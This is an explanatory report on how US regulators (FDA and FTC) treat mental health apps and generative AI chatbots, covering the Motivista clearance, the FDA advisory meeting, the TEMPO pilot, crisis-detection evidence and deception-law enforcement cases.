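Negative symptoms of schizophrenia include loss of motivation, pleasure and social contact. Antipsychotic drugs do much more for hallucinations and delusions than for these symptoms. When the FDA cleared Click Therapeutics' app Motivista, formerly CT-155, no other treatment was authorized specifically for negative symptoms (Kuntz, 2026). The FDA's clearance letter is dated 30 July (FDA, 2026), and Click announced the clearance in October. The app is for adults whose other symptoms are stable and who are already in a clinician's care.

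Click's trial, CONVOKE, was better designed than reSET's and had a clearer result than Rejoyn's. It randomly assigned 457 people to Motivista or to a control app that had a similar daily routine but offered educational lessons about schizophrenia. Over 16 weeks, scores on a nine-question interview about motivation and pleasure improved by 6.8 points with Motivista and 4.2 with the control (p = 0.0003 for the difference).

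Kuntz's article describes the benefit as "a 62% relative improvement", which is 6.8 points compared with 4.2. The app's absolute advantage over the control group was 2.6 points on a scale that goes up to 36, though pharmaphorum mistakenly gives it as 4.2. Psychiatric News' *App May Help Reduce Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia* (2026) reports that the gains came from social life and hobbies, and that the two groups did about equally well in work and school. Everyone in the trial had a smartphone and was on a stable dose of medication, so the results may not hold for someone with a new diagnosis or unstable housing.

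CONVOKE excluded anyone who had had active suicidal thoughts with a method or intent in the previous three months, or had shown suicidal behaviour in the previous six months. Investigators could also exclude anyone they judged to be at risk. These precautions are sensible in a trial of a treatment that is not for suicidality.

During the trial, 7 people in the Motivista group and 4 in the control group reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour. With about 230 people in each group, chance could easily explain a difference that small. Click's summary to the FDA reasonably calls the incidence "very low" in both groups, and its conclusion mentions that the only person who left the trial because of suicidal thoughts was in the control group. For patients aged 18 to 21, Click relies partly on "built-in app safeguards" and on labelling that recommends clinical monitoring and caregiver involvement.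 The summary does not describe the safeguards or report any test of them.

### Why a cleared treatment may still fail in a crisis

Treatment trials compare average symptom scores between groups. An app could lower depression scores by several points and still give a useless reply to the one user in fifty who types that they have collected enough pills, because those users would barely affect the average. Testing whether the app recognises that message requires sending it many such messages, along with harmless ones that look similar, and counting the mistakes. The special controls don't require this test, and nothing in the summaries for Rejoyn or Motivista suggests that anyone did it.

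Trials also have safeguards that can hide an app's failure to detect danger. In Mirai and CONVOKE, research staff asked participants about adverse events and suicidal thoughts, so they had a chance to identify someone in danger even if the app did not.

The FDA's decision has the same limits as the trial. The agency cleared Motivista "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure", which covers negative symptoms of schizophrenia. A company that advertised its cleared depression app as able to recognise a crisis would be making a claim the FDA had not reviewed.

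Authorization makes a product safer for suicidal users in other ways. A clinician is involved, the maker has to report serious injuries, and the label has to be truthful. Rejoyn is an authorized treatment for depression, but its label tells users not to expect the app to raise an alarm, so it promises less about crises than some wellness apps do.

### Breakthrough designation

Some makers, including two companies in GAO's review, advertise that the FDA has named their product a Breakthrough Device. The FDA gives this designation to devices that might treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively than existing options. The company gets more contact with FDA staff during development and priority when it applies for authorization, but it must still meet the same standard as other applicants.

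The FDA can grant breakthrough device designation before a product's main trial has finished. Click Therapeutics (2024) announced Motivista's designation on 4 January 2024, and *Prescription Digital Therapeutic for Schizophrenia Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, in Psychiatric Times, reported that the main trial, CONVOKE, was still running. The FDA therefore had no results from that trial when it granted the designation. It cleared Motivista two years and seven months later. Woebot received a designation in 2021 for a version of its chatbot meant to treat postpartum depression, but the company never got that product authorized.

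The designation shows that the FDA found an idea promising enough to deserve extra attention. It is not evidence that the product works, and it does not relate to suicide unless the company requested it on that basis. It also applies only to a particular product for a particular use. A company that holds one for a prescription version under development cannot fairly use it to sell a wellness app with the same name and logo, though most customers would not know there were two products.

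### Why authorized products struggle to make money

Pear had more authorizations than almost any other company in the field. After reSET, it obtained clearance for reSET-O, which treats opioid use disorder, in 2018 and Somryst, which treats insomnia, in 2020, according to Innolitics' list of related devices. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and sold its assets for about $6 million. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers for refusing to pay for products that worked.

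Woebot's maker closed the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and said the agency had not worked out how to regulate large language models. Cooper and colleagues also cite competition from chatbots whose makers never sought authorization. They write that, before Woebot, most companies seeking authorization for non-AI mental health tools went bankrupt during the process or soon after.

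More recent products have had drug companies behind them. Otsuka could pay for Rejoyn out of its other business. Click developed Motivista with Boehringer Ingelheim, which gave Click the marketing rights and invested $50 million in it, according to TechTarget. pharmaphorum reports speculation that Boehringer wants to invest in digital health rather than sell it. Boehringer would probably have kept the rights if it had expected large profits from Motivista.

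Payment has improved somewhat since Pear's collapse. In January 2025 Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, introduced billing codes for clinicians who supply a device authorized under section 882.5801 and manage a patient's treatment with it. For 2026 it extended the codes to devices for ADHD. But Medicare left the price of the device to its regional contractors, and many people who use mental health apps are decades too young for the scheme. When Motivista's clearance became public, Click's chief commercial officer was still saying that insurers and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, "should want" to provide coverage.

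For makers of apps with fixed lessons, cost is a better explanation for choosing wellness claims than uncertainty about the rules. The special controls fit on a page, and the FDA cleared Motivista in under eight months, but CONVOKE had to screen 1,205 people to find 457 participants and then follow them for months. Pear's history suggests that weak demand also matters. Pear had already paid to get its products authorized, but too few people were willing to pay for them when they could download a wellness app for little or nothing.

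Uncertainty matters much more for chatbots built on large language models, because the maker cannot be sure which trial the FDA would accept or what would happen when it updated the model. It faces the same costs as Click but knows less about what it has to prove. It can instead describe the product as emotional support, skip the trial and start selling. Cutting the cost of review, as Parks and Shick want, would help, but skipping review would still be cheaper. Authorization becomes attractive when it brings in money that wellness apps can't get, such as payments under the Medicare codes, or when wellness labels become riskier to use.

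### The example app

If the maker of the example app sought FDA authorization to advertise it as a treatment for depression, the app would not fit section 882.5801. That regulation covers prescription devices that add to a clinician's care, and the maker sells its chatbot by subscription to people who may have no clinician. The maker could redesign its business around prescriptions. Otherwise it would probably need to file a De Novo request with evidence that the chatbot is safe for people to use alone.

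If the FDA then authorized the app for depression based on a trial like Mirai, the maker could advertise that use, but it would still have no evidence for the claim that the app "recognises a crisis". To get that claim authorized, the maker would have to present crisis detection as a function with its own intended use and its own study. There is no obvious predicate device for this function. The diagnostic devices that the FDA described to its advisers in 2025 help assess autism and attention, not suicide risk.

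The claim "gets you help" would be hard to keep in any version of the advertisement. The prescribing clinician could provide the help only if the app could contact them, which Rejoyn cannot do. The maker would have to build that connection and find clinicians willing to answer at three in the morning.

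## How the FDA might assess generative AI chatbots

As of late 2026, the FDA has not authorized any mental health chatbot. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, Moen (2026) checked the agency's list of AI-enabled devices in September for an app company and found 1,614 authorizations, none of them for a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Authorized generative AI products are almost as rare in the rest of medicine. MedTech Dive reported that month that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that guides companies through FDA review, describes a partial exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 and whose voice agent has a limited role in talking to patients.

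The FDA is still working out how to assess generative AI chatbots. It consulted its outside advisers in November 2025 and published a discussion paper in August 2026. Meanwhile, its TEMPO pilot lets a few companies treat Medicare patients with unauthorized devices, one of which is an AI voice agent that delivers CBT by telephone.

### Why generated replies are hard to review

An FDA reviewer can read all 18 lessons in Rejoyn but can't read in advance everything a chatbot built on a large language model will say, because it writes a new reply to every message and users can type whatever they like. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) calls such replies "unbounded outputs" and warns that the software may confabulate, or present something false as fact. MedTech Dive adds that one generative device may perform several tasks, which makes the boundaries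 of its intended use harder to know. Someone who opens an app for help with sleep may ask two messages later whether to stop taking an antidepressant.

Conversation also makes chatbots harder to test. Makers of most other AI devices can keep a fixed set of examples with known answers and retest the device on them after every update. With a chatbot, as Innolitics explains, a new version may reply differently, which changes what the user says next, so a recorded conversation can't be used to test it. Testers can still send every version the same suicidal message and score the first reply, but that won't show whether the chatbot would notice danger that builds up over twenty messages.

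Many chatbot makers rent a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Those companies release new versions and retire old ones on their own schedule, so a chatbot that handled crises well in March could be running on a different model by June even if its maker changed nothing.

### The advisers' hypothetical chatbot

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical patient and product. The patient has major depression, is tearful from life stress, and has repeatedly refused therapy but would try an app. The product is a prescription chatbot that imitates conversation with a human therapist, for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. The patient would use it alone at home. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the FDA's questions and the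 committee's advice.

The committee thought such a product could bring therapy to people earlier, especially in rural areas, and could monitor how they respond. It advised makers to count adverse events and false negatives, meaning dangerous moments the chatbot misses. It did not favour waitlist controls, in which the comparison group waits for treatment. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so improvement that any attention would have produced can be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

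The advisers also wanted trial participants to resemble real patients and, according to the FDA's longer summary of the meeting, asked for as few exclusions as possible. This matters for crisis handling because some depressed people who use a chatbot at home will be suicidal. A trial that enrols them needs staff to keep them safe, but, as with Rejoyn and Motivista, the staff can hide what the app misses. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee that in his team's trial of its own chatbot, Therabot, software identified users at risk and offered them ways to reach help, while people read every message and stepped in when necessary. That was the responsible way to run the trial, but the human support could also have hidden what Therabot missed.

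The committee recommended that patients agree on an emergency plan with their clinician before they start using a chatbot, and that makers consider a "single tap" button for reaching further support, including emergency services. A button is easy to build and check, but it does not replace detecting emergencies. The committee wanted the label to include crisis information, warnings about overuse and a clear statement that the AI is not a human therapist. Several members thought the label should also describe the foundation model.

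The FDA then asked the advisers to imagine the maker widening its market in three stages. In the first, it would sell the chatbot over the counter to people diagnosed with depression. The committee would consider this only for mild symptoms, and only with evidence as strong as for supervised use and a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis. In the second, the chatbot would diagnose and treat depression by itself in people who had never seen a clinician. The advisers said that a diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidality, which current AI systems could not do reliably. In the third, the chatbot would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. The committee considered this stage the riskiest and wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

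The committee wanted an even higher standard for users aged 21 or under. It asked for large controlled trials run by specialists, separate designs for different ages, and continuous oversight by a clinician. Members were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter version for this group.

The example app resembles the last of those adult products more than the first. Anyone can subscribe without a diagnosis or a clinician, and users may be sad for any reason. But its maker doesn't claim to diagnose or treat anything, so the app can go on sale without any of the evidence the advisers asked for, even though it is close to the product that worried them most.

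### What the speakers disagreed about

The sharpest disagreements came from guests and members of the public, who spoke at the meeting but did not join the committee's deliberations. One was about wellness products. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI presented Ash as a low-risk product and argued that existing FDA frameworks already dealt with the main risks. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, replied in effect that there is no real boundary between wellness and medical use, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. When John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, asked Hull how Slingshot AI separates the two, Hull cited repeated notices that Ash cannot diagnose and that users must use it alongside professional care.

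Zuckerman's argument is stronger for crises, because a notice cannot stop a user's mood from worsening beyond what the wellness category covers. Tom Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, also doubted that reminders could overcome automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output. He thought regulators might have to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

Speakers also disagreed about when to test and who should do it. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted the FDA to assess, before authorizing a chatbot, how its behaviour might change over time. He feared that the agency would otherwise find problems only after authorization, and that companies would then use the authorization as a defence against injured customers. Zuckerman thought it nearly impossible for an understaffed agency to evaluate systems that keep changing. Jacobson proposed that developers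 test continuously while the FDA audits their methods. His plan is realistic about the FDA's resources, but it leaves testing to companies that have an interest in passing. To address this, two speakers from MIT suggested that the FDA could require makers to provide an interface through which independent researchers could simulate crises.

Speakers at the meeting also disagreed about the evidence. Jacobson reported strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating disorder symptoms in Therabot's randomized trial, while Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. *Medical groups make recommendations*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association asked for clear guidance, for the public as well as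 developers, on what enforcement discretion "means and does not mean".

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a paper with 26 questions for the public. According to the agency's web page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It covers generative AI in all of medicine, so its ideas are more abstract than the advisers' discussion of tearful patients and crisis buttons.

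The FDA might rate the risk of a software function on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four levels, from lowest to highest: information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart trouble; information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care; software that acts under the supervision of a health care professional; and software that acts on its own. The second axis is how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes as ranging from limited to severe. The more a function directs people, and the worse its errors could be, the more evidence the FDA might want.

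Covington notes that the FDA does not specify what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I, II and III.

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA suggests assessing a device's competence when reviewing it before sale. Patricia Arean, a clinical trials specialist, had similarly proposed at the committee's meeting that regulators borrow from the way health systems check clinicians' credentials. According to Innolitics, the assessment has two parts. Benchmarking runs large numbers of automated tests, perhaps with simulated patients. Clinical confirmation tests the device with real users, or people standing in for them, in realistic conditions.

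The FDA lists several ways to confirm a device's competence. A maker could run it on old patient records or silently alongside real care, but Innolitics argues that neither method suits a chatbot, because a silent chatbot cannot affect the conversation. Trained actors could play patients in set scenarios while independent clinicians judge the replies. A full prospective trial is the most expensive option. Actors seem the most practical way to test crisis handling, since real crises can't be scheduled and it would be unethical for a researcher to watch one without helping.

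A test of competence also needs something to compare the device with. DHInsights describes an "average clinician" approach, in which the clinician might be compared with a clinician and device working together or with the device alone, depending on its intended use. A maker whose chatbot has no clinician behind it would rather compare it with having nobody to talk to, but the clinician is the better comparison if the maker advertises that the product recognises a crisis, because readers will expect something like a competent person's judgement.

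The FDA holds that a company building a device on a foundation model must evaluate the finished product. Covington reports that the agency asked how device makers could detect and respond to a model supplier's updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. The agency also proposed letting model developers voluntarily file information about their models, which device makers could then cite. Such a file would not authorize the model for any use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

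The most important question for crisis claims is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This appeals to companies and makes sense for software whose behaviour changes anyway, but it works less well for missed crises. A maker can easily count how often its detector went off. To find the crises the detector missed, someone has to read conversations it didn't flag, or learn what happened to users who stopped writing, since a death might never appear in the company's data.

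### The example app on the two axes

The example app's advertisement promises that it "recognises a crisis and gets you help". Where the app falls on the FDA's first axis depends on what "gets you help" means. These placements are inferences from the FDA's own examples:

| What the app does | How independently it acts | What an error could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lists helpline numbers in a menu | Informs without directing | A number that no longer works |
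| Detects a crisis and tells the user to call a helpline now | Informs and directs an action | A suicidal user gets a breathing exercise instead |
| Detects a crisis and alerts a clinician | Acts under supervision | Nobody sees the alert in time |
| Detects a crisis and contacts emergency services | Acts alone | Police arrive at the home of someone who was safe, or nobody comes |

If the maker means only a helpline number, the app belongs in the first or second row. Placement on the second axis is less debatable. Every design except the menu relies on the software to notice a crisis, and a miss could end in death, so those three belong at or near the severe end. The second axis concerns what happens when the output is wrong, so this placement holds even if a maker objects that its helpline message is only information, a point the FDA's first axis would partly support.

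The app's ordinary conversation might rate higher on the first axis than its crisis message. Innolitics classes an AI that delivers therapy under clinicians' supervision as taking action. If that is right, an app that delivers much the same conversation without a clinician is acting alone. Adding clinicians would therefore lower the app's risk on the FDA's grid but make it look more like a medical service under the wellness policy.

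All of this applies only if the crisis function is a device that the FDA chooses to regulate, which the discussion paper left unsettled.

### Comments and doubts about legal authority

Comments closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* puts the number at more than 500 and describes competing views on how the agency should proceed. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

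These groups have disagreed about AI devices before. When the FDA asked how to monitor such devices after sale, it received more than 100 comments. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing frameworks. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a similar split after the advisers' first meeting on generative AI. AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby, argued that the FDA already had sufficient tools, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its pathways.

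The FDA may not have the power to do everything it describes. The agency said the paper does not address whether its ideas fit within existing law. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for review before sale seem to fit, but those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. She is also sceptical that the FDA will accept more uncertainty before sale. If she is right on both counts, companies would face the usual burden of proof before sale, and the agency would have less control than it wants over a product that keeps changing.

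Formal guidance could take years. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices generally in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. From 2020, for example, it accepted plans in which makers set out future software changes, several years before Congress expressly authorized such plans. The FDA's decisions on the first generative products may therefore shape the rules more than the 500 comments do.

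### TEMPO

Parks and Shick recommend the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot as a middle course. It is tied to ACCESS, a model under which Medicare makes recurring payments for managing a patient's chronic condition. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the conditions covered include high blood pressure, diabetes, obesity, chronic musculoskeletal pain, and depression or anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, including behavioural health.

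Through the pilot, a company can ask the FDA for enforcement discretion, which means the agency would not enforce the requirement for authorization before sale, and possibly the rules on investigational devices, informed consent and ethics review boards. In the Federal Register (2025) notice that set up the pilot, the agency said it might attach conditions such as cautions on the label and record-keeping. The discretion covers the device only when a company offers it to or through organisations taking part in ACCESS. A company that sold the same product to the public as a treatment for depression would still need authorization.

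In return, participants must collect data on how the device performs in real use. The FDA asks candidates for performance goals, a statistical analysis plan and a timetable for applying for authorization. It also suggests interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress. A candidate must show that its device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help. The device must also be part of clinician-supervised treatment and must not pose a potential for serious risk to patients.

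The FDA named the first participant, the glucose monitoring company Dexcom, in July 2026. By 21 August there were four, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Cadence offers a tool for managing high blood pressure. SonderMind has a smartphone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic, a London company, offers the AI voice agent, called Unpacked.

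The FDA's TEMPO pilot includes generative AI for mental health. Patients can call Limbic's Unpacked from an ordinary landline for scheduled 20-minute CBT sessions and can check in at any hour. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians review sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. According to Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, the company gave the FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies, to get into the pilot.

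The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their intended uses in the pilot. Innolitics therefore goes too far in concluding from Limbic's admission to the pilot that the FDA found enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market. Admission also does not predict a favourable decision later. The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device* adds that nobody has specified what will happen to a device, or its patients, if the data are inconclusive.

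Limbic's published research is still the best public example of the evidence a company can show the FDA for a generative therapist. In a randomized study in *Nature Medicine*, which Innolitics describes in detail, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapist competence, against 3.2 for the ordinary models, and beat the human therapists. The result held across four foundation models, which suggests that a maker can limit any drop in performance when a supplier changes its model. But the volunteers had said they were not at risk of harming themselves, and the study did not follow them to see whether they got better.

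In the same research, Limbic's crisis detector had an F1 score of 0.69 on a set of 2,626 messages. The detector checks each message for signs of suicidal thinking or a risk of abuse to others, and passes anyone at risk to a human. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the detector would miss about three risky messages in ten. Innolitics suspects that the set includes messages Limbic used to tune its software, which would inflate the score. The detector may miss a smaller share of people in crisis than of risky messages, because one person may send several, and Unpacked also has clinicians watching. Without those clinicians, a score of 0.69 would be weak support for an advertised safety claim.

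Neither of the mental health products in TEMPO is meant for people in crisis. Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders. SonderMind's app is unsuitable for people experiencing suicidality, according to MedTech Dive. Both exclusions are sensible and help to keep the products within the pilot's limit on serious risk. But as a result, the FDA will learn little from the companies' data about how a chatbot handles a suicidal user, except when someone's condition changes during treatment.

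The example app could not join TEMPO in its present form because it has no supervising clinician and its maker sells it directly to subscribers. If the maker hired clinicians and applied, it would probably have to do as Limbic does and turn away the people its claim "recognises a crisis" is likely to attract.

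## Deception law: the FTC and state attorneys general

An app's maker is subject to deception law even if the app's wording keeps it outside the FDA's device rules. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It covers what companies tell their customers, so it applies to wellness apps, authorized devices and general-purpose chatbots. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Nobody approves advertisements in advance, but a company that promises its product can recognise a crisis should already have evidence that it can.

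### The test for deception

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

When a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The agency gives the example of a cure marketed to the terminally ill. The audience for a mental health chatbot includes people who are frightened, exhausted or severely depressed, so their understanding of a claim like "gets you help" matters more than a calm reader's. Materiality is rarely hard to show, because the FTC presumes that claims about health and safety influence customers.

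Advertisers must also have substantiation, meaning evidence for a factual claim before they make it, because anyone who reads "recognises a crisis" will assume the company has grounds for saying so. If the company has none, the advertisement is deceptive even if the app later turns out to work. This makes enforcement much easier, because a regulator can ask the company for its evidence instead of proving that the detector fails.

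### What evidence the FTC expects

Health and safety claims require "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022), which replaced a 1998 guide for makers of dietary supplements, explains this phrase. It draws on more than 200 cases the FTC had settled or won since 1998, some of them about health apps. Like the FDA's wellness policy, it interprets the law and does not add to it.

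Covington's *FTC Issues New Guidance on Health-Related Claims* (2023) gives the FTC's definition of "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Experts in the relevant condition must conduct and evaluate the research objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. There must also be enough good research to support the claim in light of everything else known on the subject. A company can't cite its one favourable study and ignore four others.

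The FTC generally expects randomized controlled trials in people for claims about health benefits. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues New Guidance Regarding Health Products*, the agency sets no minimum number of trials and cares more about their quality, but wants results that are statistically significant and clinically meaningful. The FTC's wording is stricter on statistical significance than the FDA was with Rejoyn, which it cleared although the main analysis in the product's trial narrowly missed significance.

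Lawyers for advertisers objected to the FTC's Health Products Compliance Guidance. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* argues that the FTC turned a flexible standard into a demand for randomized trials for every claim, whereas the 1998 guide accepted some evidence from population studies. Case law partly supports them. In a 2015 case about pomegranate juice, a federal appeals court let the FTC require one randomized trial for disease claims but rejected a blanket requirement for two. The agency has also softened its position, telling an industry meeting in 2023 that not every claim needs a clinical trial, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023).

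According to McDermott's *FTC Issues New Health Products Compliance Guidance*, the amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, how feasible it is to get the evidence, the consequences if the claim is false, and what experts consider reasonable. For a crisis-handling claim, the consequences call for strong evidence, since a user who relies on a false one could die. Feasibility seems to support requiring less, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a suicidal crisis.

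The claim that a chatbot "recognises a crisis" is a claim about accuracy. Testing it usually means comparing the chatbot's answers with those of competent clinicians on the same conversations. This is much cheaper than a treatment trial, so a maker would struggle to argue that the evidence was too expensive to get.

### Implied claims and disclaimers

The FTC holds advertisers responsible for what their words and pictures imply. In one of its examples, nasal strips are sold to stop snoring. Snoring is a main symptom of sleep apnea, a serious breathing disorder, so readers may infer that the strips treat the disorder. According to King & Spalding's *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore*, the FTC considers the advertisement deceptive unless the seller has evidence that the strips treat sleep apnea or adequately discloses that they aren't meant to. A chatbot advertisement that shows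 someone sobbing on a bathroom floor at 3 a.m. could likewise imply, without mentioning suicide, that the app is suitable for a suicidal user.

McDermott reports that the FTC regards the qualifiers "helps", "may" and "promising" as probably inadequate when the evidence is thin. By contrast, the FDA's wellness guidance accepts some claims because they include the phrase "may help". A maker could therefore follow the FDA's suggested wording exactly and still have trouble with the FTC.

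A disclaimer can narrow a claim but can't reverse it. In the nasal strip example, an adequate disclosure stops readers from inferring something the seller never stated. A notice that an app is "not for emergencies" is much less likely to work if the headline says the app will recognise one, because the two statements conflict. The FTC warned in its 1983 statement that accurate information in the text may not correct a false headline, since reasonable people may only glance at the headline, and that fine print may not be enough.

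Wysa's 2026 home page promises safety but has a disclaimer about crises in its footer, so an investigator would ask what impression the whole page leaves. Wysa could reasonably defend the word "safe" by arguing that safe everyday support differs from emergency care. That argument would be less convincing as a defense of its statement to a British audience that the AI continuously looks for signs of crisis.

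### What past cases punished

The FTC and the states have applied these rules to brain games, heart monitors and an AI tool that detects AI writing, but not to a crisis detector.

| Company and year | Enforcer | Claim at issue | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumosity, 2016 | FTC | Brain games improve daily performance and delay mental decline | $2 million |
| Cardiio, Runtastic and Matis, 2017 | New York | Phone apps measure heartbeats | $30,000 in total |
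| BetterHelp, 2023 | FTC | Health information stays private | $7.8 million |
| Cerebral, 2024 | FTC | Data stays private, and users can cancel easily | More than $7 million |
| Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Texas | Fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | None |
| Workado, 2025 | FTC | 98% accuracy | None |

Lumos Labs sold subscriptions to Lumosity, a set of online games that it said trained the brain. It advertised that playing several times a week would help people at work and school, delay age-related mental decline, and reduce problems linked to conditions such as stroke and post-traumatic stress disorder. The FTC alleged that the company lacked the science to support these claims. Getting better at a game with practice doesn't show that a person's memory will improve in everyday life. The settlement barred the company from claiming benefits for real-life performance, ageing or health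 conditions without competent and reliable scientific evidence. The company also had to give subscribers an easy way to cancel.

A chatbot maker risks the same mistake if it advertises improved mental health based on the number of users who say they feel better after a conversation. For example, the 91% figures that Wysa and Slingshot AI advertise do not measure illness.

The FTC's case against Workado is closer to crisis detection, because the product sorted text into two categories. Workado sold an AI Content Detector that estimated whether a person or a machine had written a passage. The company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT, according to the Federal Register (2025) notice on the proposed order. It said it had developed the tool using blog posts and Wikipedia entries, among other material. The FTC alleged that the underlying model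 had been trained to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing on general content found 53% accuracy, barely better than chance.

The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order prohibits the company from describing how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year, then annually for three years.

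Testing a crisis detector on one kind of text does not support claims about how it performs on another. A detector might do well on adults who write "I want to kill myself" and badly on teenagers who use slang or make dark jokes, so a company that sells the app to both should test it on both. Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) cautions that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

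New York's attorney general had made a similar point in 2017. Matis, an Israeli company, said its app My Baby's Beat could turn a smartphone into a fetal heart monitor, but it had never compared the app with a real fetal monitor. Cardiio and Runtastic sold apps that measured heart rate, and the state objected that they hadn't properly tested their claims for people exercising hard. The three companies agreed to disclose more about their testing and to post notices that the apps were not medical devices and lacked FDA approval. The penalties were tiny, but Matis's app posed a serious danger. A pregnant woman worried about her baby might hear a reassuring sound and stay at home, much as a suicidal user might take comfort from a chatbot that failed to detect the risk.

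In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals generative AI software that summarised patients' conditions for staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI presents as fact.) The attorney general's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises, and to tell customers about foreseeable harms from its products. A rate like this depends on what the company counts as severe, who checks the summaries, and how many they read. A claim that a chatbot handles 99% of crises correctly depends on similar choices.

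The best-known cases about mental health services, BetterHelp and Cerebral, were mainly about privacy. BetterHelp connects customers with human therapists online. The FTC alleged that it promised to keep their information private and then shared email addresses and facts from a health questionnaire with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. It had also displayed a seal that implied compliance with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, although no government agency or outside body had checked its compliance. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million, which went to customers, and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising.

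Cerebral, a telehealth company that treats mental health conditions, advertised "safe, secure, and discreet" services. According to the FTC, it then shared sensitive data about nearly 3.2 million people with companies such as LinkedIn and TikTok, and made it hard to cancel. The 2024 order restricted Cerebral's use of health data for advertising and required it to make cancellation simple. The word "safe" referred to personal information, and the FTC did not try to determine whether either company's treatment worked or how either responded to suicidal customers.

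Privacy cases are easier to bring because company records show where the data went, and no expert has to judge the quality of a conversation. Privacy cases can also bring in more money. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering customers' losses. It can seek penalties when a company breaks an existing order or certain other laws, and some of the claims against Cerebral fell under one of those laws. A company that makes a false accuracy claim may therefore only have to promise not to repeat it, as Workado did.

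### The "therapist" bots and the FTC's information orders

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and every state attorney general to investigate Character.AI and Meta. Users of both companies' services had created chatbots that presented themselves as therapists. The groups complained that some of the bots claimed professional licences and promised confidentiality, even though the companies' terms allowed them to use what people typed.

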